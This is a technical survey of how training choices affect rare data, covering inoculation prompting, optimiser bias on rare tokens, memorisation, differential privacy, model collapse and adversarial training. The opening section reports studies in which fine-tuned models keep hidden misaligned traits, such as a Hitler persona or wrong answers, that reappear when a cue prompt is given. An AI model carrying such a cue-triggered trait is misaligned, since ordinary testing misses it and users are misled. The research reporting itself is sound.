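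The method is also sensitive to wording. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with mistakes, but the instruction was much less effective with "respond" in place of "behave". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to draw out harmful traits, possibly because the original model refuses the request.

Inoculation restricts where a trait appears but does not remove the trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking personal answers that match Hitler's biography. The model said "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for its name in the format of the training data. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the trained models rarely or never did so, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put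 that instruction back. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates, though the rates varied a lot between training runs.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation instruction present, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Dubiński and colleagues found that this hidden misalignment grew with the training data's average surprise across five levels of unfamiliarity.

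Whether a prompt brings a trait back may depend little on what the prompt means. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the instruction, and sentences that negated the word often still produced misaligned behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt tends to bring the trait back if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

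So inoculation limits how far an example's influence spreads, but the model can still produce the response when a cue prompts it. This is a drawback if the trait is unwanted, because a test with ordinary prompts can miss it.

### Learning rare classes quickly

The optimiser uses the gradient to calculate how far to move each weight. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate.

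SGD reaches the right balance for a rare output eventually, but it can take a very long time. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which each class has its own weight and its frequency, π, scales the gradient. After t steps with learning rate α, the remaining error is:

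(1 − απ)^t × initial error

With α = 1, a class that makes up 10% of the data halves its error in about 7 steps, while one that makes up 0.01% needs about 6,900. A much larger learning rate would speed up learning on the rare class but make it unstable on the common one.

In a dataset with only two classes, slow progress on a rare one hardly affects the average loss. It matters much more in language, which has a long tail of rare words that together make up a large share of the text. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the least frequent groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. The same gap appeared when they gave an image dataset a long tail. It also appeared when every training step used the whole dataset, so the random sampling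 of rare examples was not the cause.

Adam treats each weight separately. At every step, it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient, g.
2. It updates a running average of recent gradients: m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g.
3. It updates a running average of their squares: v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g².
4. It changes the weight by −(learning rate) × m / (√v + ε).

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects m and v for having started at zero. If a weight's gradient is always 0.001, then m and √v both settle at 0.001 and the weight moves by one learning rate per step. If the gradient is always 10, the weight moves by the same amount. The model therefore no longer has to learn a class slowly when its gradients are small because it is rare.

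An extreme version, sign descent, uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. Kunstner and colleagues studied a simplified setting where each class has a single, distinct input. They proved that under gradient descent the loss on a class falls in proportion to 1/(πt), where π is the class's share of the training data and t is training time. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on π.

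Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps a gradient average for each whole matrix of weights. This average is a sum of independent directions, some much stronger than others, and Muon gives them all the same strength. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that common facts produce the strong directions and rare facts produce the weak ones, so giving them equal strength lets the model learn both at similar speeds.

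Researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model did well on the most frequent people whether it was trained with SGD, Adam or Muon. On the rare ones, it did better with Adam than with SGD, and better still with Muon. In a separate experiment on web text, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. Using Muon only for the parts of the network thought to store facts gave a loss of 3.59, nearly the full benefit.

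One theoretical analysis compares Muon, gradient descent and Adam on a one-layer model that learns two groups of facts, one more frequent than the other, with embeddings at right angles to one another. By the time the model gives the best-learned fact a probability close to 1, Muon has brought the worst-learned fact to nearly the same level. Under gradient descent, the probability of the worst-learned fact at that same point goes to zero as the number of facts grows. Adam can behave either way, depending on how the model represents the facts.

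### Where Adam comes to rest

A model can learn a rare token quickly and still give it the wrong final probability. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam's division by recent gradient size upsets the balance between the rare large push and the many small ones. The paper analyses RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging in step 2.

Suppose a token appears in exactly one of every 100 minibatches, β2 is 0.95, and the model's probability for the token is exactly right. Under SGD, the 99 small downward pushes cancel the upward one. Under RMSProp, the token's appearance produces a large gradient, which raises v. The optimiser therefore divides the upward push by a large number, and the token's logit rises by only about 4.5 learning rates, the maximum for any single step with this β2, however surprising the token is. Then v decays, so the optimiser divides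 each downward push by a smaller number than the last. By Kar's formulas, the 99 downward steps total about 20 learning rates. The logit therefore falls over successive cycles until the token's probability is well below its frequency.

How far it falls depends mainly on the ratio of two lengths of time. If a token has frequency q and each minibatch contains B tokens, a rare token appears about once every 1/(qB) steps. The running average v has a memory of about 1/(1 − β2) steps. Dividing the first by the second gives:

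κ = (1 − β2) / (qB)

Over one gap between appearances, v shrinks by a factor of about e^κ, so √v shrinks by e^(κ/2) and the downward steps grow by the same factor. Averaged over the gap, they are (2/κ)(e^(κ/2) − 1) times as large as they were at the start. The token's probability has to be lower by that factor for the pushes to balance again. When the gaps are long and regular, this gives:

final probability / true frequency = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

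Kar's example uses β2 = 0.95 and a batch size of 4,096. The frequencies in the table's first column follow from those settings.

| How often the token occurs | κ | Final probability as a share of true frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,200 | 0.1 | 97.5% |
| 1 in 82,000 | 1 | 77% |
| 1 in 164,000 | 2 | 58% |
| 1 in 410,000 | 5 | 22% |
| 1 in 819,000 | 10 | 3% |

A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally. The model only takes longer to reach the same wrong probability.

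Real tokens arrive at irregular intervals. When Kar simulated random arrivals, the formula stayed roughly right for κ below 1 but badly understated the bias for κ above about 2. In one simulation with κ near 5, tokens ended up at about 3% of their true frequency instead of the predicted 22%. The downward push grows faster than the length of the gap, so an occasional very long gap adds more bias than several short ones can offset. When κ is above 1, two settings with the same κ can also have different biases.

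Kar then trained a small language model on artificial text, where the true probabilities were known. In the table below, rare tokens are those that appeared fewer than 0.05 times per minibatch on average. The last column shows how far the model's predictions were from the true distribution, so lower is better.

| Optimiser | Average probability of rare tokens, relative to their frequency | Distance from the true distribution |
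|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 80% | 0.094 |
| Adam, β2 = 0.95 | 7% | 0.228 |
| Adam, β2 = 0.999 | 94% | 0.159 |
| AMSGrad, β2 = 0.95 | 87% | 0.124 |

AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that divides by the largest v so far, removed most of the bias, as the theory predicts. Giving Adam a longer memory, with β2 at 0.999, also removed most of it. This version of Adam brought rare tokens closest to their proper frequency, but it still fitted the true distribution worse than AMSGrad or SGD. The bias therefore can't explain all of the difference in fit.

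### Speed and bias are separate questions

Kar's results are compatible with those of Kunstner and colleagues. SGD moves slowly towards the right probability for a rare token, while Adam moves quickly towards one that may be too low. The 20% shortfall under SGD in Kar's language model comes from unfinished training and should shrink with more steps. Adam's 93% shortfall with β2 = 0.95 comes mostly from where it settles, so more steps would not remove it. Which optimiser gives better probabilities for rare tokens depends on training length, β2 and batch size.

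The two theorems about sign descent reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about batches. Kunstner and colleagues proved that sign descent learns all classes equally fast when every step uses the whole dataset, so even the rarest class contributes to every gradient. Kar proved that, in a model that learns only token frequencies, sign descent keeps lowering the logit of any token that appears in fewer than half of the minibatches. Such a token is absent from most steps, and those steps only lower its logit. This bias occurs only when training uses small minibatches and the optimiser divides by recent gradient size.

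A model that learns faster with Muon and stores rare facts efficiently can still underestimate the probability of rare tokens, because developers normally use Muon for the inner layers and Adam for the output layer.

Adam's division unintentionally limits the influence of rare tokens, because it weakens specifically the steps in which they appear. This probably narrows the model's outputs slightly, making rare words less probable than they should be. It isn't loss of plasticity, because Adam learns rare classes faster than SGD does, and changing β2 changes the final probability. It is still unclear whether large language models write fewer rare words for this reason. Developers often pretrain them with millions of tokens per minibatch. With four million tokens and β2 = 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than 1 in 80 million. Fine-tuning usually uses much smaller batches, so a substantial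 part of the vocabulary can be rare enough for the bias to matter.

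## Memorising rare examples, and what is lost when training suppresses them

Adam weakens the steps in which rare tokens appear, but only as a side effect. Developers also limit the influence of unusual examples on purpose, because some are mistakes, attacks or private records. How much this harms a network depends on what it gains from fitting examples unlike any others in its training data. When the data have a long tail of rare cases, a model may have to memorise single examples to be accurate on new ones. Textbooks long treated this kind of memorisation as overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training set instead of general patterns.

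### The memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation by comparing training with and without one example:

memorisation score = P(right label, trained with the example) − P(right label, trained without it)

Both probabilities measure how often training produces a network that labels the example itself correctly, given random variation in things like the network's initial weights. Suppose that 95 of 100 networks trained on the pet photos label a particular hairless cat correctly, but only 20 of 100 do if the developers leave that photo out. Its score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. For an ordinary tabby, 99 of 100 networks might be correct with or without its photo, giving a score of 0, because the other tabby photos contain the same information.

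A high score means that the network fitted a label it could not predict from the rest of the data, but the label may be wrong. If someone labels a photo of an ordinary tabby "dog" and the network fits that label, the photo gets a high score.

### Why a learner should fit examples it sees once

Suppose the 10,000 pet photos include many distinct kinds of picture, and that seeing one kind doesn't help with another. Most photos belong to common kinds. The rest belong to 1,000 uncommon kinds or 10,000 freak kinds, with these frequencies:

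| | Uncommon kinds | Freak kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Kinds expected to appear exactly once in training | 368 | 99 |
| Share of future photos from those once-seen kinds | 3.7% | 0.01% |

If the classifier doesn't fit these 467 photos and guesses between "cat" and "dog" on their kinds, it gets half of them wrong, and its error rate on future photos rises by about 1.8 percentage points. Almost all of this increase comes from the uncommon kinds. Fitting the freak photos barely lowers the error rate, so a classifier that could identify them might as well skip them. But it has only one photo of each kind and can't tell from that how often the kind will come up again, so it has to fit all 467 to avoid the increase.

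Feldman proved a general version of this:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong

Here τ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in training. In the pet example it is 0.79/n, where n is the number of training examples. Feldman also calculated τ for 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In that case τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit those single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

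The argument still holds when some labels are wrong. If each once-seen label has a 90% chance of being right, fitting it gives 90% accuracy on that kind, compared with 50% from guessing. The gain is therefore 40 percentage points, down from 50 with perfect labels. The argument does not apply to a mislabelled photo of a common kind, because the network can learn the right label from the other photos, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

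The argument depends heavily on the assumption that learning one kind of example doesn't help with the others. A model doesn't need to memorise a rare cat breed if it looks like other cats. The argument fits arbitrary facts better, such as a stranger's birthday that appears only once in a language model's training data.

### Tests on image networks

Exact memorisation scores for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of a dataset, and for each image compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

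On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, about 32% of the training images had scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, probably because the high-scoring images were a mixture of mislabelled, ambiguous and merely atypical ones. But some of them must have been useful, because removing them lowered accuracy.

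In a second test, Feldman and Zhang traced the benefit to individual images. They looked for memorised training images that each raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs. These included 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image. When they trained without the paired training images, which made up at most about 2% of the training set, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

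Some pairs were near-duplicates, which exaggerate the value of memorising. Most of these had effects above 40 points, but more than 80% of all the effects were smaller than that. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class, had only 35 pairs. Memorisation therefore matters most in datasets with many rare kinds of example and few examples per class.

These experiments measured accuracy, not rigidity.

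*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) came closer to testing how a network handles something new. Each input consisted of three images of characters, and the network had to predict the sum of their values. Ten unusual characters each appeared only once in training. The test inputs combined two of these characters, which no training input did.

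One network, which processed each image separately and added up the results, had a test loss of 0.18. With strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each step, its test loss was 2.87, although its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.02. The test loss of a network with a more flexible final stage rose less, from 0.14 to 0.64. A third network, which mixed the three images together from its first layer, had a loss of about 23 with or without weight decay, so memorising helped only where the network could reuse the parts. The networks trained with weight decay may have failed because they had not learned the rare characters well enough to combine them, which is a simpler explanation than an inability to adapt. The test also reused the training images of those characters, so it did not measure whether the networks could recognise a new drawing of one.

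### Memorising irrelevant details

A network may have to store more than the labels of examples it has seen only once. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks in which accurate learners must also keep details that are irrelevant to the answer.

In one of them, the learner has to identify which cluster an item comes from. Suppose every item has 1,000 yes-or-no features. For each cluster, 500 of them have fixed values and the other 500 are coin flips. After one example from a cluster, the learner can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to store them all. After ten examples, each coin-flip feature has a 1 in 512 chance of having had the same value every time. About one of the 500 still looks fixed, and the learner can discard the other coin-flip features.

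Brown and colleagues proved that, in tasks like this, every learner with near-optimal accuracy must retain an amount of information proportional to the size of the whole training set, and that a substantial part of that information is irrelevant to the task. The result holds for any training algorithm and any type of model. It assumes the clusters are independent, which is a big simplification for language and images, though the researchers expect weaker versions to hold without that assumption. They also trained small classifiers on artificial data of this kind and, using only the classifiers' outputs, reconstructed examples that the classifiers had seen only once.

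Memorising rare examples conflicts with protecting privacy. Language models can reproduce phone numbers and addresses from their training text, and unusual people's records are both the most sensitive and the most important to memorise for accuracy.

### Robust and trimmed losses

The most direct way to limit an unusual example is to change the loss. For an error e, the Huber loss with threshold c is:

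- ½e² if |e| ≤ c
- c(|e| − ½c) if |e| > c

The gradient of the Huber loss equals the error e when e is small and stays at c or −c when e is large. In the café walk example, the learner that treated any error above 10 minutes as 10 was using a Huber loss with c = 10.

In classification, the gradient on a logit is already at most 1 in size, so robust losses for noisy labels often go further and shrink it more as the label's predicted probability falls. One such loss replaces −ln p with (1 − p^a)/a, where p is that probability and a is between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient by p^a. With a = 0.7, a label with a probability of 0.9 keeps about 93% of its usual gradient, and one with a probability of 0.001 keeps about 0.8%.

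This also changes the probabilities the classifier learns. If the true frequencies of the possible labels are f, the average loss is lowest when each label's probability is proportional to f^(1/(1 − a)). With a = 0.7, the exponent is about 3.3. If photos of a certain kind have the label "dog" 90% of the time and "cat" 10% of the time, the classifier will learn probabilities of about 99.93% and 0.07%.

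This is a clear improvement if all those "cat" labels are typing errors, but if the label really varies, the loss has almost eliminated from the model's predictions an outcome that happens one time in ten. This limit on influence can therefore directly narrow a model's outputs and make it overconfident. Longer training won't remove the effect, because it comes from the loss itself. The same formula applies when a language model chooses between two phrasings, and there both are usually legitimate.

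A trimmed loss is a blunter method, which discards the highest losses in each minibatch, say the top 10%, and averages the rest. Early in training, correctly labelled rare examples also have high losses, as D'souza and colleagues found with their atypical images, so trimming discards them along with the mislabelled ones. A discarded example contributes no gradient, so its loss may stay high, in which case trimming will keep discarding it.

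Feldman and Zhang's removal experiment gives a rough idea of how much trimming hurts on fairly clean data, although they selected images by memorisation score instead of loss. With heavily mislabelled data, trimming can easily do more good than harm. Feldman's argument also suggests that, instead of relying on high loss alone, trimming should target examples whose labels contradict those of many similar examples, since those labels are probably wrong. Examples with no similar ones should be kept because they may be correct. Raising the weight of rare groups has the opposite weakness to trimming, since it also amplifies any errors in them.

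*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* argues that many methods fail because they treat rare classes, atypical members of a class and noise as one problem. It describes signs that could separate atypical members from noise. For example, independently trained networks tend to agree more on valid rare examples than on outliers.

### Clipping gradients for privacy

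Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result of training. In its simplest form, it requires that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much any network can memorise. Suppose networks trained without a certain photo label it correctly 5% of the time. With ε = 1, networks trained with the photo can label it correctly at most 2.72 × 5%, or 13.6%, of the time, so the photo's memorisation score can't exceed 0.09.

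The usual way to train a neural network privately limits each example's gradient and hides what remains under noise:

1. The training program computes a separate gradient for every example in the minibatch.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the program shrinks it to that limit.
3. It adds up the gradients, together with random noise whose size is proportional to the limit.
4. It divides the total by the number of examples and takes an ordinary step.

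This procedure satisfies a slightly looser version of the definition, which allows a tiny probability of exceeding the e^ε limit.

The same limit on gradient size applies to every example, but it affects common and rare examples very differently. Suppose the limit is 1 and the noise in a given direction is typically about 1. If 200 photos of a common kind each contribute 0.5 in that direction, they add up to 100 and the noise hardly matters. The limit cuts a lone rare photo's gradient from 10 to 1, which is no bigger than the noise. Fifty photos of the same rare kind could add up to 50, and the network would learn from them.

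Feldman reports that one set of private networks reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy. Those networks used a different privacy method, based on noisy votes by networks trained on separate parts of the data, so the figures show only in general terms how much accuracy is lost with private training. Feldman also describes experiments in which the images that only the private networks got wrong were mostly outliers or atypical, and others in which accuracy fell most for poorly represented groups.

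Better engineering may reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy, but the results of Brown and colleagues suggest that it can't always eliminate the loss. In their tasks, a model has to keep details of examples it saw only once to be accurate, and differential privacy limits how much of that detail it can keep.

For medical records or private messages, losing a few points of accuracy may be acceptable. The limit also helps against poisoning, where an attacker plants training examples to change a model's behaviour, because no single planted example can have much effect. It offers less protection against a group of planted examples, since with ten of them the factor becomes e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 when ε = 1.

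Privacy training makes a network respond too little to a single informative example. It deliberately limits learning from individual examples, but the network can still learn from a large enough group. The accuracy results don't show excessive invariance or loss of plasticity.

### Pruning and compression

Pruning removes weights from a network after training. In the simplest version, developers delete the weights closest to zero, often most of the total, and then train the network a little more so that the remaining weights can compensate. Other compression methods store each weight with fewer digits or train a smaller network to imitate the original. All of these methods reduce the memory or computation needed to run a model.

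None of these methods singles out rare examples, but there are reasons to expect accuracy to fall most on them. The extra training will tend to restore a pattern that thousands of photos share, because the pattern affects the loss on all of them. It is less likely to restore a detail that helps with only one photo, since that detail has little effect on the total loss. Brown and colleagues argue more generally that a model can't contain more information about its training data than the number of bits needed to write the model down, so in tasks where accuracy requires storing whole examples, enough compression must reduce accuracy. In some of their tasks, the model could be exponentially smaller if it had plenty of data, because it would no longer need to store irrelevant details.

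Feldman's theory offers an explanation for earlier findings that compression affects some subgroups more than others. Feldman and Zhang expect compression to affect under-represented groups disproportionately, but they did not prune any networks. They found that memorisation happens mostly before the last layer. When they retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network, using features it had already learned, just 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full training. Keeping the last layer intact would therefore not be enough to protect rare cases from pruning.

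A more direct experiment switched off selected neurons. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* reports that networks often store a memorised example in only about five neurons or channels. The researchers also developed a training method that steers memorisation into neurons chosen in advance. Switching those neurons off cut accuracy on the memorised examples from 100% to 3% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. The narrower gap is weak evidence of better learning, because the gap can shrink when training accuracy falls. Still, removing memorised examples selectively would be useful for label errors and private data, where ordinary pruning is too imprecise.

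Some pruned networks might also adapt less well to new data because they have fewer weights to adjust, but a fall in accuracy on rare groups doesn't establish this.

### Filtering the data

Developers of language models collect far more web text than they want to use, and much of it is spam, broken formatting or repetition, so they filter it before training. A perplexity filter runs each document through an existing language model and measures the average surprise per token in bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, so a document averaging 5 bits per token has a perplexity of 32. The filter discards documents with perplexity above a threshold, and sometimes also those with suspiciously low perplexity. A quality filter instead uses a classifier trained to tell good reference text, such as encyclopedia articles, from ordinary web pages.

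A perplexity filter discards training text to which an older model assigns low probability. This removes scrambled text, but it may also remove a clear account written in a dialect that was rare in the older model's training data. If the filter discards everything in that dialect, inputs that would have been rare for the new model become out-of-distribution, and weighting can't fix this because there are no examples left to weight.

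In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, however, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) found that mixing web text with web pages that another model had rewritten in a clear, encyclopedia-like style gave better overall results than unfiltered web text alone, even though the unfiltered text had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to those of the test sets. They trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web and model-written text. Some words that were common in the test sets but rare or absent in a training set did have higher losses, as expected from poor coverage.

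These experiments compared datasets, not filters, so developers can't use them to choose a filtering threshold. They suggest that a filter can improve a model's average loss while making the model worse on the text the filter excludes. Developers can check for this by measuring loss separately on dialects, specialist subjects and minority languages, and by sampling what the filter rejected. Higher loss on an excluded dialect would not by itself show rigidity.

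### Training on model-generated data

Rare cases can also disappear without anyone rejecting them when each new model learns from the previous model's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting model collapse, in which models first lose the tails of the original distribution and later produce output that barely resembles it.

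Chance alone can start the process. Suppose an image generator has learned the exact frequency of every kind of picture in the 10,000 pet photos. It generates 10,000 new photos, the next generator learns the frequencies in those, and so on. The original photos included three hairless cats, so the first generated set should contain about three, but it has a 5% chance of containing none. The number drifts up and down over the generations. If it reaches zero, it stays there, because no later generator is trained on a picture of a hairless cat.

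The table shows how often a kind of photo would have disappeared, by a standard approximation for this sort of random drift.

| Photos of that kind in the original data | Gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

Shumailov and colleagues show that if this continues for long enough, only one kind will remain. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the expected number of generations before total collapse in this model is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. For a dataset as large as the public web, that would be trillions of generations, but the rarest kinds can disappear within a few.

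Real models also make errors of their own. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of the training passages, and fine-tuned the next generation on those. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real test text rose from about 20 to 28. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

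Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also produced some that it would almost never have generated, so real variety was shrinking while a new tail of errors grew. Part of the narrowing probably came from beam search, which the researchers used to generate the text. Beam search looks for high-probability continuations, so it leaves unlikely ones out of the next model's training data.

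This is much closer to narrowed outputs than anything the accuracy tests measured, because the text the models wrote changed from one generation to the next. But the narrowing happens across a series of models. Each may be learning its own training data well, and that data no longer contains the missing cases, so the narrowing isn't evidence of loss of plasticity.

The obvious remedy is to keep the original data. If the three real hairless cats are in every training set, their number can never fall to zero. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Test loss rose with every generation when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. The larger amount of data didn't explain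 the difference, since models trained on a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated data still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of the result for linear models. If new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the i-th generation's output makes up 1/i of the training set, and the error it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the total error stays bounded however many generations there are.

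A model can lose the tail of its data even when its average error stays bounded. In the same paper, image generators trained on accumulating photos of faces still produced both men and women but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses and accessories. Schaeffer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement about whether it is a threat. They expect no catastrophic rise in average loss under realistic conditions, but they do expect models to lose some of the tail of the real data. They say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

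It is also unclear how much real data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a geometric analysis that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. The type of generated text also matters. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, models trained on one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, given a large amount of data. Training only on model-written textbooks gave notably higher loss. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually beat plain web text, while one with two-thirds did worse. These experiments covered only one generation of training on generated text, so they can't show what would happen over repeated generations.

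Even counting rare cases may not reveal the damage. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained generators of small clothing images on a mixture of fresh real images and the previous generator's output, some of it with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had scattered the typical bags and pushed other kinds of clothing just across the classifier's boundary into "bag", so a developer who tracked only the number of bags would have missed the loss. The main experiments used only 128 training examples per round, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models.

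## Training against perturbed inputs and for rare groups

Adversarial training and group reweighting train hardest on inputs with a high loss, whereas trimmed losses discard the examples that a model gets most wrong. Adversarial training creates difficult inputs by altering ordinary ones, while group reweighting gives more weight to rare kinds of example already in the data. The two methods are mathematically very similar, but adversarial training can cause excessive invariance, while group reweighting usually reduces it.

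### Finding the worst small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model answer wrongly, often by changes too small for people to notice. Adversarial training, the standard defence, produces such inputs during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, state the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

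min over weights of: average over examples (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its label and δ is the change. A change is usually allowed if it moves no pixel value by more than a fixed radius, ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the usual radius for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, is 8/255, about 3% of that range. For each photo, training goes roughly as follows:

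1. The program adds a small random change.
2. It works out whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises it.
3. It pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original.
4. After about ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, it takes a gradient step on the weights, using the altered photo and the original label.

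A toy cat detector shows why this penalises sensitivity. The detector multiplies each of a photo's 3,072 pixel values by a weight of either 0.03 or −0.03 and adds the results. One cat photo scores 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for "cat". The worst allowed change moves every pixel value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score. This lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.03 × 8/255, or about 2.9, and the probability falls to 0.29. In general, the score drops by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so training on the altered photo favours smaller weights. Training keeps the weights on a pattern of pixels only if the pattern helps classification by more than the attack can undo.

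Adversarial training makes the network lose some useful information. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), adversarially trained models were less accurate on ordinary test images than standard models, and their accuracy fell slightly further when the perturbation radius rose from 4/255 to 8/255. *ExGrad* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for TRADES, a version of adversarial training with an adjustable penalty. Tripling the penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84.9% to 82.4% and raised accuracy under one standard attack from 50.2% to 53.1%. These drops in accuracy don't establish that the networks became excessively invariant to changes in the input.

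### A radius that reaches another class

Suppose the images are handwritten digits, white on black, and ε is 0.4. Brightening some black pixels from 0 to 0.4 can add faint strokes to a 1, so that people read it as a 4. This change is within the radius, so adversarial training may include the new image with the label "1". If training succeeds, the network will classify a legible 4 as a 1. The altered image is an invariance-based adversarial example, an input for which the model's prediction stays the same even though the correct label has changed.

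Jacobsen gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same answer for every image. This classifier is useless, but it is perfectly robust in the usual sense because no alteration to an image can change its answer.

A smaller radius only partly solves the problem, because distance in pixels poorly matches human judgment. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Tramèr and colleagues, includes a goldfinch photo altered once with random noise, which leaves the bird recognisable, and once by replacing the bird with a pineapple. The two changes are the same size by a standard measure, so a radius that covers the first also covers the second.

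A distance measure that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the problem. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying perfectly, because anyone who had it could give a new image the label of the nearest labeled image.

### Experiments with altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program rotated, shifted and otherwise adjusted training images of other digits to find a close match, then altered the test digit to look more like that match. One version changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 out of 784 in the successful cases. Another could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

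The researchers then tested an ordinary network and five robust models, two of them adversarially trained, on the images that people now read as a different digit.

| Alteration | Successful alterations | Ordinary network agreed with people | Robust models agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55 of 100 | 80% | 27–58% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3 | 21 of 100 | 33% | 0–19% |
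| Any pixels, by up to 0.4 | 37 of 100 | 51% | 8–27% |

Every robust model did worse than the ordinary network on every kind of alteration. The researchers also trained networks with radii from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the radius grew, and even networks trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one. The second result is stronger evidence that the penalty on sensitivity causes the invariance, because these networks differed mainly in radius.

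Even a mathematical guarantee did not help. One model was proven to give at least 87% of test digits their original label under any change within a radius of 0.4. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within that radius, and the model's labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, and the alterations had often changed which label was right.

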